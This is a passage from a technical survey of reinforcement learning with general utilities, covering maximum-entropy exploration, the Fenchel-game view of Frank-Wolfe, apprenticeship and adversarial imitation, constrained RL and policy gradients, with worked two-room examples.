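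The proof follows the shortfall $\Delta_t=F(d^*)-F(d_t)$ through one iteration. Smoothness ensures that a step gains what the linear approximation promises, minus at most $\eta^2\beta$. The promised gain is at least what a step towards the optimum $d^*$ would give, because the planner looks for the best policy under this reward. It can miss by $\varepsilon_1$, and errors in the density estimate cost up to $2\beta\varepsilon_0$ more. Finally, concavity implies that $\langle\nabla F(d_t),d^*-d_t\rangle$ is at least $\Delta_t$. Together these facts give

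$$\Delta_{t+1}\le(1-\eta)\,\Delta_t+\eta\,(2\beta\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\eta\beta),$$

so each iteration removes a fraction $\eta$ of the shortfall and adds a small error. After $T$ iterations,

$$\Delta_T\le Be^{-\eta T}+2\beta\varepsilon_0+\varepsilon_1+\eta\beta.$$

With the chosen settings the four terms are $0.1\varepsilon$, $0.2\varepsilon$, $0.1\varepsilon$ and $0.1\varepsilon$, which leaves room to spare.

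For entropy, the smoothing constant is $\sigma=0.05\,\varepsilon/|S|$, and the bound becomes

$$T\ \ge\ \frac{400\,|S|}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{10\log|S|}{\varepsilon}.$$

This worst-case figure is very conservative. For the two-room example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about 564,000 iterations, while the run in the table was within 0.02 of the maximum after one iteration.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn them too. The planner of Hazan and colleagues counts transitions, treats rarely tried states as if they paid the maximum reward, and keeps its counts from one reward function to the next. Up to logarithmic factors, the whole procedure needs

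$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{|S|^3}{\varepsilon^6}$$

episodes, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The second term is the cost of estimating the mixture's occupancy afresh in every iteration, and it grows 64-fold each time the permitted error is halved.

### The experiments

Hazan and colleagues tried the algorithm on three simulations: a car that must rock its way out of a valley, a pendulum, and a four-legged robot called Ant. For the density oracle, they divided the state space into bins and counted visits. The car needed only 90 bins and the pendulum 64. Ant has 29 state variables, which they reduced to its horizontal position and five random combinations of the rest. For the planners, they used neural networks trained by standard reinforcement learning. For the utility, they used the divergence of a uniform target from $d$, the more aggressive alternative to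 entropy.

In all three simulations, the entropy rose steadily and the agent soon learned to reach the accessible states. As the mixture grew, the Ant agent also visited more distinct positions in the same amount of time. However, the experiments compared the method only with a random agent, so they show that it works with neural networks but not that it beats other ways of exploring.

The number of bins is also a problem. Ant's reduced state space has about 194 million, and each density estimate used 100,000 steps, so the agent could visit at most one bin in 1,900 per estimate.

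### Fewer episodes, or none

*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) removed the resource-intensive density estimates. Its algorithm, EntGame, maximises the sum of the entropies of the state-action distributions at each step of an $H$-step episode. It keeps a running count of all visits and turns the counts into a forecast $\bar d$ of where the agent will go. The reward for a state-action pair is $\log(1/\bar d)$, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the transitions. The agent plans for this reward, runs a single episode, and updates the counts. This is a two-player game between the forecaster and the agent, and Frank-Wolfe is one case of such a game. A second version, RegEntGame, adds entropy regularisation to the planning.

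| Method | Episodes needed, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^3+S^3/\varepsilon^6$ |
| EntGame | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2+HSA/\varepsilon$ |
| RegEntGame | $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2+H^8S^4A/\varepsilon$ |

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. RegEntGame has the best leading term, but its second term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(H^6S^3)$. With ten states and ten steps, that threshold is one in a billion. At ordinary accuracies, EntGame has the better guarantee.

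*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) presents a method that avoids the loop of estimating and replanning. When Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni tried methods that repeatedly recompute the reward $-\log d$, they saw oscillations like those in the two-room example and had to blend successive rewards to get stable results. Storing every past policy, as the mixture requires, can also take a lot of memory.

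Their algorithm, EVE, maximises the long-run entropy of state-action pairs. They object to discounting here because it gives little weight to anything more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away. EVE begins with a reference policy $\pi_0$ and a penalty for departing from it. With the penalty at its standard strength, the solution comes from iterating one equation for a positive function $u$:

$$u(s,a)\leftarrow\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{s',a'}P_0(s',a'|s,a)\,u(s',a')}{\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}P_0(s,a|\bar s,\bar a)\,/\,u(\bar s,\bar a)}},$$

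where $P_0$ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to another under $\pi_0$. The numerator looks ahead to the pairs that can follow, and the denominator looks back to those that can come before. The new policy chooses actions in proportion to $\pi_0(a|s)\,u(s,a)$. It then becomes the reference policy for the next round, and the penalty disappears as the two converge.

In a grid world with a cliff, EVE reached higher entropy in fewer iterations than the baselines, which included Hazan and colleagues' algorithm. But the experiment used known transition probabilities, and the theory covers only deterministic environments in which every state-action pair is reachable from every other, so it doesn't apply to the two-room example.

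### Several agents at once

A mixture policy visits different places in different runs. With several copies of a simulator, its members can run at the same time. De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents*, train $m$ agents to maximise the entropy of their pooled visits, which splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar d)=\frac1m\sum_i H(d_i)+\frac1m\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(d_i\,\|\,\bar d),\qquad \bar d=\frac1m\sum_i d_i.$$

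The first part measures how widely each agent explores, and the second measures how much the agents differ. In the two-room example, suppose one agent always goes left and the other always goes right. Each has an entropy of 0.325, and the divergence term adds 0.624, which brings the total to the maximum, 0.949.

De Paola and colleagues also prove that a distribution with low entropy takes fewer samples to estimate, which favours specialised agents over identical ones. The proof assumes independent samples, but successive states of one run are not independent. In two small grid worlds with 43 states each, teams of two to six agents covered more states than a single agent allowed the same number of runs. De Paola and colleagues then put a reward on one state at a time and trained new agents on the stored data alone. Agents trained on a team's data could reach more of the goals than those trained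 on the single agent's data.

### Measuring entropy in large state spaces

Counting visits stops working when the agent almost never sees the same state twice. *SUN* (2026) notes that with fine bins, nearly every occupied bin holds one sample, so the measured entropy depends only on the number of occupied bins. Binning also ignores how samples are spread within each bin. In one illustration, two distributions occupy the same nine bins and have the same binned entropy, $\log 9$, but they differ by more than 3 nats under a finer measure.

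That finer measure uses distances between samples. For $n$ samples in $D$ dimensions, let $\rho_k(i)$ be the distance from sample $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is

$$\hat H=\psi(n)-\psi(k)+\log c_D+\frac Dn\sum_{i=1}^n\log\rho_k(i),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function (close to a logarithm) and $c_D$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Samples far from their neighbours lie in thinly visited regions and raise the estimate, so a reward based on $\log\rho_k$ sends the agent towards such regions without any model of the density. *K-Myriad* (2026) uses an estimator of this type for parallel agents in continuous spaces and notes that its bias vanishes as the number of samples grows. With finite samples some bias remains, and *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves limits on the bias and variance for a related family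 of entropies.

Distances between camera images mean little, so researchers usually measure distances between features that a neural network extracts from the images. If the network keeps learning, the distance between the same two states keeps changing, and so does the reward. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) keeps the features fixed for this reason. But what counts as even exploration then depends on the choice of features. If they place the states in one region farther apart, the agent will spend more time there.

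### What even coverage is good for

One use is reward-free exploration, in which the agent explores first, then receives an arbitrary reward function and must produce a near-optimal policy for it without exploring further. Maximum entropy is a poor objective for this. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) cites a result that, with this objective, the number of samples needed grows with $|S|^5$, while for the best methods it grows only with $|S|^2$. Tiapkin and colleagues showed that a maximum-entropy policy can be found with few samples, but that policy may collect too little data in the states that matter for a later task.

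Ridel and Cohen start from a different utility, the log-barrier $F(d)=\sum\log d_h(s,a)$, summed over states, actions and time steps $h$. It is closely related to the divergence that Hazan and colleagues used in their experiments. Its shadow reward is $1/d$. When a share falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, this reward rises from 100 to 10,000, while the entropy reward rises only from 3.6 to 8.2. At the optimum $d^*$ no other policy earns more under the frozen shadow reward, so for every policy $\pi$

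$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^*_h(s,a)}\le|S||A|H.$$

No policy can therefore spend much time in states that the exploring policy almost never visits, which is the kind of coverage needed when the task is unknown.

Earlier work optimised this utility with Frank-Wolfe, which required altering the logarithm to limit its gradient and took a number of iterations that grew as a high power of the problem size. Ridel and Cohen instead run one online learning algorithm with the reward $1/(c+N_h(s,a))$, where $N_h(s,a)$ counts past visits. The constant $c$ caps the reward for state-action pairs that are hard to reach under any policy, because errors there barely affect the return. Ridel and Cohen also prove that reward-free exploration needs at least on the order of $|S|^2|A|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which matches the best known methods up to logarithmic factors.

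Even coverage can also make an agent that already has a task more robust. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add a multiple of the state entropy to the ordinary return. They prove that, up to a constant, this equals the return under the worst reward in a set around the original, and that this worst reward is reduced most in the states the agent visits most. In a manipulation task, they placed an obstacle on the best path after training. The agent with the entropy term often got around it because it had learned several routes, whereas random actions only add noise around one route. However, the entropy term can make a risk-averse agent's results arbitrarily worse, and its benefit shrinks when the entropy is estimated from few runs.

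### Where it misleads

Entropy counts all states equally, even those that don't matter. Suppose an agent can move freely among ten places, one of which has a screen that shows one of 1,000 images at random at each step. If the image is part of the state, there are 1,009 states, and perfectly even coverage means spending 99% of the time in front of the screen. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that EVE is poorly suited to this "noisy TV" problem.

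Visiting many states also doesn't guarantee learning much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example that is almost the same as the two-room one. The agent does not know which of two possible worlds it is in. From the start state, the action "test" leads to the left room in one world and to the right room in the other, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The action "random" leads to either room with equal probability, so it reveals nothing. Neither room has an exit. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing "test" gives an entropy of 0.325 in either world, and always choosing "random" gives 0.949. Every policy that maximises entropy therefore avoids the only informative action, and afterwards the agent can only guess which world it is in.

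This result concerns a single run of the finished policy. An algorithm that restarts many times during training, such as Hazan and colleagues' algorithm, may well try "test". Viteri and colleagues show that rewarding the expected information about which world is real would select "test". But that objective depends on how the agent's observations would differ between possible environments, so it is not a function of the occupancy measure in any one of them.

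## How does a convex objective become a game with a changing reward?

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm alternates between computing a reward from the agent's past visits and finding a policy that maximizes that reward. Zahavy and colleagues assign these tasks to a reward player and a policy player in a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Frank-Wolfe is then one of many possible pairings of strategies for the two players, and a single proof covers all of them.

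Work on this game usually minimises a convex cost $f=-F$.

### From a cost to a game

A convex function lies on or above all of its tangents, and at every point at least one tangent touches it. The height of the function at a point is therefore the height of the highest tangent there. The Fenchel conjugate turns this picture into a formula. For a vector of slopes $\lambda$, with one entry for each state-action pair, it is

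$$f^*(\lambda)=\sup_d\,\big[\lambda\cdot d-f(d)\big].$$

This is how far we must lower the plane $\lambda\cdot d$ so that it just touches $f$ from below. The lowered plane is the tangent with slope $\lambda$, so

$$f(d)=\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\,\big[\lambda\cdot d-f^*(\lambda)\big],$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of gradients that $f$ takes on the occupancy polytope (with its boundary points added). If $f$ is differentiable, the maximum is at $\lambda=\nabla f(d)$.

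Let $L(d,\lambda)$ stand for the expression in the last pair of brackets. Minimising the cost then becomes a game:

$$\min_d f(d)=\min_d\max_\lambda L(d,\lambda)=\max_\lambda\min_d L(d,\lambda).$$

The second equality holds by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the order of play does not matter. The theorem applies because $L$ is linear in $d$ and concave in $\lambda$, and both players choose from convex, bounded sets.

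For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $f^*(\lambda)$ is constant, so the policy player only has to minimise $\lambda\cdot d$. This is the same as maximising the expected return for the reward $-\lambda$, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The objective's nonlinearity enters only the other player's problem, through $f^*$.

In the two-room example, suppose that an expert's runs end in the left room 70% of the time, and that the cost is the squared distance from the expert's state occupancy $d_E=(0.1,\,0.63,\,0.27)$. In terms of $p$ the cost is $1.62\,(p-0.7)^2$. Its conjugate is $\lambda\cdot d_E+\tfrac14\|\lambda\|^2$, which gives the payoff

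$$L(d,\lambda)=\lambda\cdot(d-d_E)-\tfrac14\|\lambda\|^2.$$

The reward player's best response to a given $d$ is $\lambda=2(d-d_E)$, and substituting this gives the squared distance. If the agent goes to the left room too often, $\lambda$ is positive for that room, so the reward there is negative.

### The meta-algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues adapt a procedure that Jacob Abernethy and Jun-Kun Wang published in 2017. They call it a meta-algorithm because it leaves open how each player decides. In each round $k=1,\dots,K$:

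1. The reward player picks $\lambda^k$ on the basis of the earlier occupancy measures $d^1,\dots,d^{k-1}$.
2. The policy player receives the reward $-\lambda^k$ and returns a policy with occupancy measure $d^k$.

The output is the average $\bar d=\frac1K\sum_k d^k$, which is the occupancy measure of a mixture policy that picks one of the $K$ policies with equal probability.

A simple strategy for the reward player is "follow the leader", which means choosing the $\lambda$ that would have done best against all the earlier policies together. That $\lambda$ is the gradient of $f$ at the average so far. In the example, if $\bar p$ is the share of earlier rounds in which the agent went left, the reward is $1.8\,(0.7-\bar p)$ in the left room and minus that amount in the right. Suppose that the agent starts by going left and afterwards always plays a best response:

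| Round | Reward, left room | Policy | Share of rounds going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | left | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.54 | right | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.36 | left | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.06 | left | 0.75 |
| 5 | −0.09 | right | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.18 | left | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.06 | left | 0.71 |
| 8 | −0.03 | right | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.14 | left | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.06 | left | 0.70 |

No single policy in the table goes left 70% of the time, but after ten rounds their average does. In later rounds the average moves away from 70% again, by at most $0.7/K$.

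The reward player must take earlier policies into account. If it responded only to the latest policy, the agent would alternate between left and right, and the average would settle at 50%.

### Why the average converges

The proof uses a concept from online learning, the study of repeated decisions whose losses may change in any way from round to round. If a player chooses $x_k$ in round $k$ and the loss function for that round is $\ell_k$, the player's average regret is

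$$\bar R_K=\frac1K\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K\ell_k(x_k)-\min_x\sum_{k=1}^K\ell_k(x)\Big].$$

Average regret compares the player's losses with those of the best single choice in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm guarantees an upper bound on its average regret that shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, whatever the losses are.

In the game, the policy player's loss in round $k$ is $L(d,\lambda^k)$ and the reward player's is $-L(d^k,\lambda)$. Call their average regrets $\bar R^\pi$ and $\bar R^\lambda$, and let $d^*$ be the occupancy measure with the lowest cost. Then

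$$\begin{aligned}
f(\bar d)&=\max_\lambda\frac1K\sum_k L(d^k,\lambda)\\
&=\frac1K\sum_k L(d^k,\lambda^k)+\bar R^\lambda\\
&=\min_d\frac1K\sum_k L(d,\lambda^k)+\bar R^\pi+\bar R^\lambda\\
&\le f(d^*)+\bar R^\pi+\bar R^\lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $L$ is linear in $d$, so the payoff at the average is the average payoff. The next two lines apply the definition of regret, once for each player. The last line holds because the minimum is at most the value at $d^*$, and $L(d^*,\lambda)\le f(d^*)$ for every $\lambda$ since no tangent to $f$ rises above $f$.

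The average policy is therefore within the sum of the two average regrets of the optimum. Standard algorithms for either player have an average regret of at most a constant times $1/\sqrt K$, which gives

$$f(\bar d)-f(d^*)\le O\big(1/\sqrt K\big).$$

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds. A policy player that knows the current reward and plays an exact best response to it every round has no positive regret, so the error comes entirely from the reward player.

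Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021), in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game*, trace the idea of solving games in this way to the 1950s, and show that many classical optimisation methods are instances of it. Frank-Wolfe is the pairing of follow-the-leader with best response. The leader's choice is the gradient at the current average, the best response is the corner of the polytope that Frank-Wolfe steps towards, and averaging is the step. If round $t$ gets weight $t$, so that later rounds count more, the newest policy enters the mixture with weight $2/(t+1)$, a common choice of step size for Frank-Wolfe. The regret bound then gives an error of at most

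$$\frac{8\beta D}{T+1}$$

after $T$ rounds, where $\beta$ is the smoothness constant of $f$ and $D$ bounds the squared diameter of the set. This is better than $1/\sqrt T$ because a smooth $f$ has a strongly curved conjugate, and follow-the-leader has low regret when losses are curved.

### Why the last reward and the last policy are not enough

When the reward player has found the optimal $\lambda^*$, the reward $-\lambda^*$ is the shadow reward frozen at $d^*$. As with entropy, occupancy measures other than $d^*$ may also maximize this reward. In the example it is zero everywhere, so an agent trained on it may follow any policy. How often each best response came up during the rounds determines $d^*$, and $\lambda^*$ does not include those frequencies.

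The last policy has the opposite problem. In the example, it either always goes left, with a cost of 0.146, or always goes right, with a cost of 0.794, no matter how small the cost of the average becomes.

Taking small steps instead of best responses does not necessarily help. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the game $\min_x\max_y xy$, whose solution is $x=y=0$. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$, $x$ becomes $x-\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y+\eta x$. The squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step, so the players spiral outwards.

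In a small environment, one can use the mixture directly or apply the recovery formula to it. With neural networks, averaging the parameters of all the past policies does not reproduce the mixture, because a network's behaviour is not linear in its parameters. When Moskovitz and colleagues tried this on a problem with only two states, the averaged network did not converge.

Moskovitz and colleagues propose ReLOAD, an algorithm for constrained problems whose last policy converges. It replaces the current gradient $g_k$, which an ordinary method uses, with $2g_k-g_{k-1}$. This extrapolates the latest change in the gradient and makes the iterates spiral inwards. Both players have to use this update, because in some games the cycling persists when only one does. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the policy and the reward converge together in finite environments.

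Although the reward settles down, this is consistent with the result that no fixed reward is enough. Because the policy and the reward change together during training, the policy approaches the right point among all those that are optimal for the final reward. In the experiments, agents trained on the final reward alone did worse than ReLOAD.

In one experiment, a simulated two-legged body had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Under the standard method, the agent switched back and forth during training and usually ended up either lying on the ground, which meets the limit, or walking normally, which exceeds it. With ReLOAD, it learned to walk on its knees. Plots averaged over several training runs made the standard method look stable because the swings cancelled out. The convergence proof does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for these agents is purely experimental.

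Other guarantees for the last policy can require many samples. Lin and colleagues, whose own guarantee is for a mixture, cite one that needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$. When the environment is small and known, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes gradient steps directly on the occupancy measure instead of on policy parameters. Its game against an adversary is then convex for one side and concave for the other, and the method provably approaches a global solution. With policy parameters, the paper guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes no longer help.

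### Matching an expert

Imitation methods used this scheme years before the general theory. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that an expert maximises an unknown reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$, a weighted sum of known features of the state. For a driver, the features might include speed and the distance to the car ahead. Let $\Phi(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$, which is linear in the occupancy measure. If the agent's totals are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's for every $w$ of length at most 1. The agent can therefore perform about as well as the expert without learning the expert's reward.

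The simpler of their two algorithms keeps a mixture of policies with feature totals $\bar\Phi$. It sets the reward weights to $w=\Phi_E-\bar\Phi$, where $\Phi_E$ are the expert's totals, so the agent is rewarded for whatever it has done too little of. It then finds an optimal policy for this reward and adds it to the mixture in the proportion that brings $\bar\Phi$ closest to $\Phi_E$. In the two-room example, this takes one iteration. If the mixture starts as "always left", the best response is "always right", and mixing in 30% of it matches the expert exactly.

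Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, prove that this is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm for the squared distance to the expert's totals. Plain Frank-Wolfe is slow to remove poor policies that entered the mixture early, because their weight shrinks only as new policies are added. The equivalence suggested adding "away steps", which reduce that weight directly. The number of iterations then grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ in Abbeel and Ng's analysis. Abbeel and Ng's other algorithm, the max-margin method, recomputes all the mixture weights in every round, which makes it a Frank-Wolfe variant with a similarly fast rate. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the rewards of that method as classifiers. Each one separates the expert from every policy found so far, and the agent then looks for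 a policy that the classifier misclassifies as the expert.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, made the game explicit. Their reward player uses multiplicative weights, an algorithm that keeps a positive weight on each feature and updates it by

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta(\Phi_i(\pi_k)-\Phi_{E,i})},$$

then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Features on which the agent lags behind the expert gain weight. With $m$ features, the number of rounds grows only with $\log m$, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $m$ itself.

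Requiring positive weights also assumes that more of each feature is never worse. The agent then maximises its smallest surplus over the expert. Suppose the expert's totals on two features are 0.5 and 0.4, and some policy achieves 0.6 and 0.5. That policy is better by 0.1 for every permitted $w$, so the algorithm prefers it to exact imitation. Syed and Schapire's method can therefore produce a policy substantially better than the expert's. In their catalogue of convex problems, Zahavy and colleagues list the quantity it minimises as the largest absolute difference from the expert, but this would penalise the better policy. The largest shortfall, which may be negative, fits the method better.

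Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the features with a neural network. The network, known as a discriminator, learns to tell the agent's visits from the expert's, and the agent gets a high reward where the discriminator takes it for the expert. Zahavy and colleagues derive this reward from the cost

$$f(d)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(d_E\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(d+d_E).$$

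Its gradient is $\tfrac12\log(2D)$, where $D=d/(d+d_E)$ is the probability that a given visit came from the agent, if both contribute equally many visits. In the two-room example at $p=0.9$, a perfect discriminator attributes 56% of the visits to the left room to the agent, but only 25% of those to the right room. The rewards are −0.06 and 0.35, so the agent should go right more often. At $p=0.7$ the discriminator can only guess, and both rewards are zero. (Some methods for discovering skills maximise a cost of this form, which makes the problem nonconvex.)

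The theorem allows GAIL to update its policy a little in each round instead of computing a best response. But GAIL usually trains the discriminator on recent behaviour and keeps the last policy, so the theorem's guarantee for the average over rounds does not apply to it.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the same duality to language models, for goals that depend on how often a model gives each final answer. Computing these frequencies directly is intractable because a model can reach one answer through a huge number of texts. The Fenchel conjugate introduces a score for each answer. While the scores are fixed, the model only has to maximise an expected score, which can be estimated from samples. Adding the same constant to all the scores changes nothing, because the frequencies sum to 1.

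### Handling constraints

A limit on an expected total is another case in which a fixed weight fails and an adjustable one works. To maximise the return $r\cdot d$ subject to $c\cdot d\le\theta$, the game uses the payoff

$$L(d,\mu)=-r\cdot d+\mu\,(c\cdot d-\theta),\qquad\mu\ge0.$$

The policy player receives the reward $r-\mu c$, and the other player raises the multiplier $\mu$ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit. In the earlier problem, the left room gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent may spend at most 0.6 of its time there. When $\mu$ is below 1, the agent goes left and exceeds the limit by 0.3, so $\mu$ rises in proportion. When $\mu$ is above 1, the agent goes right and is 0.6 below the limit, so $\mu$ falls twice as fast. The agent therefore goes left in two rounds out of three, and the average has $p=\tfrac23$, the optimum.

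Zahavy and colleagues extend this to convex constraints $g_i(d)\le0$, such as a minimum entropy. Each $g_i$ has its own conjugate and slopes $v_i$. The products $\mu_iv_i$ would make the payoff non-concave, but replacing each product with a single new variable restores concavity. The policy player still receives a single reward. However, follow-the-leader becomes harder to use, because the other player's best payoff is infinite whenever the agent violates a constraint.

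Zahavy and colleagues tested an entropy constraint on Deep Sea, a grid in which only one exact sequence of moves leads to the single positive reward. The constraint required the agent, a standard deep reinforcement learning system called Impala, to keep the entropy of its state visits above half the maximum. Impala performed very poorly without the constraint, but with it did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, a method that uses estimates of its uncertainty to explore. The researchers describe their experiments as a proof of concept, with a basic agent and no tuning. Deep Sea is also small enough for the agent to count its visits to each state, which is rarely possible in larger problems.

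Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, drop the objective and ask only for a policy that meets the constraints. At each step the agent records a vector of measurements $z$, for example whether it hit a rock and which cell it is in. The expected discounted total $\bar z$ must lie in a convex set $C$. If $C$ is a cone, meaning that scaling any of its points by a positive number gives another of its points, then the distance to it is

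$$\mathrm{dist}(\bar z,C)=\max_\lambda\ \lambda\cdot\bar z,$$

where $\lambda$ has length at most 1 and satisfies $\lambda\cdot x\le0$ for every $x$ in $C$. (For other bounded convex sets, adding one constant measurement produces a suitable cone.) The best $\lambda$ points from the set towards $\bar z$, so the reward $-\lambda\cdot z$ pays the agent for moving back. After $T$ rounds, the distance of the average is within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the smallest possible, plus the errors of the learning algorithm and of the estimates of $\bar z$.

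Two shortcuts make the method practical. If some policy meets all the constraints, it earns at least zero under every $\lambda$, so the learner can stop as soon as its own reward reaches zero. The learner can also store old policies and reuse one that already earns enough under the new reward. The reward player adds almost nothing to the running time. In the experiments, it updated at most 66 numbers, compared with 8,704 in the policy network.

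Miryoosefi and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid in which a Mars rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. They required a failure probability of at most 0.2, a minimum return, and visits within a distance of 0.12 from an even spread over part of the grid. The algorithm met the safety limit after about 8,000 steps, roughly as fast as an existing method, and could also enforce the even spread, which the existing method cannot. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) applies the same kind of game to warehouses and extends its analysis to objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure.

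### How many samples the game needs

Two kinds of policy player use data differently. One solves each round's reinforcement learning problem almost to optimality, and the other makes a single update per round.

For the first kind, solving a problem to accuracy $\varepsilon_k$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_k^2$ samples. If the reward player's average regret after $K$ rounds shrinks as $1/K$, about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds are enough. Solving round $k$ to accuracy $1/k$ takes on the order of $k^2$ samples, so the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$. If the regret shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$, the same calculation gives $1/\varepsilon^4$.

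For the second kind, Zahavy and colleagues analyse UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities and plans for the most favourable ones. They prove that its usual regret bound survives when the reward changes arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the agent knows the current reward. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the average regret after $K$ steps is on the order of

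$$DS\sqrt{\frac{A\log K}{K}},$$

so $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough. Here $D$ is the diameter of the environment, the expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route, for the worst pair of states. In the two-room example it is infinite, because neither room has an exit, so the bound is empty there. Zahavy and colleagues conjecture that any reinforcement learning algorithm can cope with a known, changing reward in this way.

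The $1/\varepsilon^3$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ figures both assume that the reward player has the true occupancy measures, which in practice it must estimate. Zahavy and colleagues say that estimating each one from fresh runs brings the total back to $1/\varepsilon^3$, and they cite Hazan and colleagues for this. In that paper's bound, however, these estimates account for a $1/\varepsilon^6$ term. Zahavy and colleagues suggest learning the transition probabilities from all past data, then using the learned model to compute each policy's occupancy measure. They conjecture that this would lower the total to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same as for ordinary reinforcement learning. EntGame has since reached that rate for entropy with a different method.

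## Can policy gradients optimise a general utility directly?

The game with a changing reward usually returns a mixture of policies. A policy gradient method instead keeps a single policy with parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly changes them in the direction that increases the objective fastest. It needs a way to compute the gradient, but not a Bellman equation for the objective.

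### The ordinary gradient with a different reward

For ordinary return, the policy gradient theorem states that

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_s d_\theta(s)\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Following this gradient makes actions with a high $Q$ more likely, above all in states that the agent visits often.

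Return is also $\sum r(s,a)\,d_\theta(s,a)$, so its gradient equals $\sum r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a)$. For a general utility, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial F(d_\theta)}{\partial d(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s,a).$$

The only difference is that the shadow reward replaces $r$, so the gradient of $F$ is the ordinary policy gradient for the shadow reward, held fixed at its current value. Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove this for any differentiable utility, concave or not, in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*.

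Here is one step in the two-room example, with entropy as the utility and $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. We start from $p=0.9$, where $\theta=2.20$.

1. The occupancies are 0.1, 0.81 and 0.09, which gives shadow rewards of 1.30 in the start state, −0.79 in the left room and 1.41 in the right.
2. A reward of 1 per step in a room is worth 9 in total from the start state. So $Q$ is $1.30-9\times0.79=-5.80$ for going left and $1.30+9\times1.41=13.97$ for going right.
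3. The probability $p$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)=0.09$, and the start state has weight 0.1. The gradient is $0.1\times0.09\times(-5.80-13.97)=-0.178$.
4. With a step size of 5, $\theta$ falls to 1.31 and $p$ to 0.79.

| Step | $p$ | Reward, left | Reward, right | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.79 | 1.41 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.66 | 0.65 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 0.58 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.937 |
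| 3 | 0.49 | −0.19 | −0.22 | 0.949 |

The policy itself approaches $p=\tfrac12$, so averaging is unnecessary. But the steps must be small enough. A step size of 50 would move $p$ straight to about 0.001, where the entropy is only 0.33. If the right room gave a fixed reward, the same step would do no harm, because the right room would still be better afterwards.

### Estimating the shadow reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment supplies the reward. Here the agent has to calculate it from $d_\theta$, which it knows only through samples. The obvious method is to run the policy several times, count the visits, and insert the estimated shares into the partial derivatives of $F$. With few runs this can go badly wrong. At $p=0.9$ in the two-room example, ten runs all miss the right room 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy reward there is then infinite. (Smoothing the entropy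 makes it finite.)

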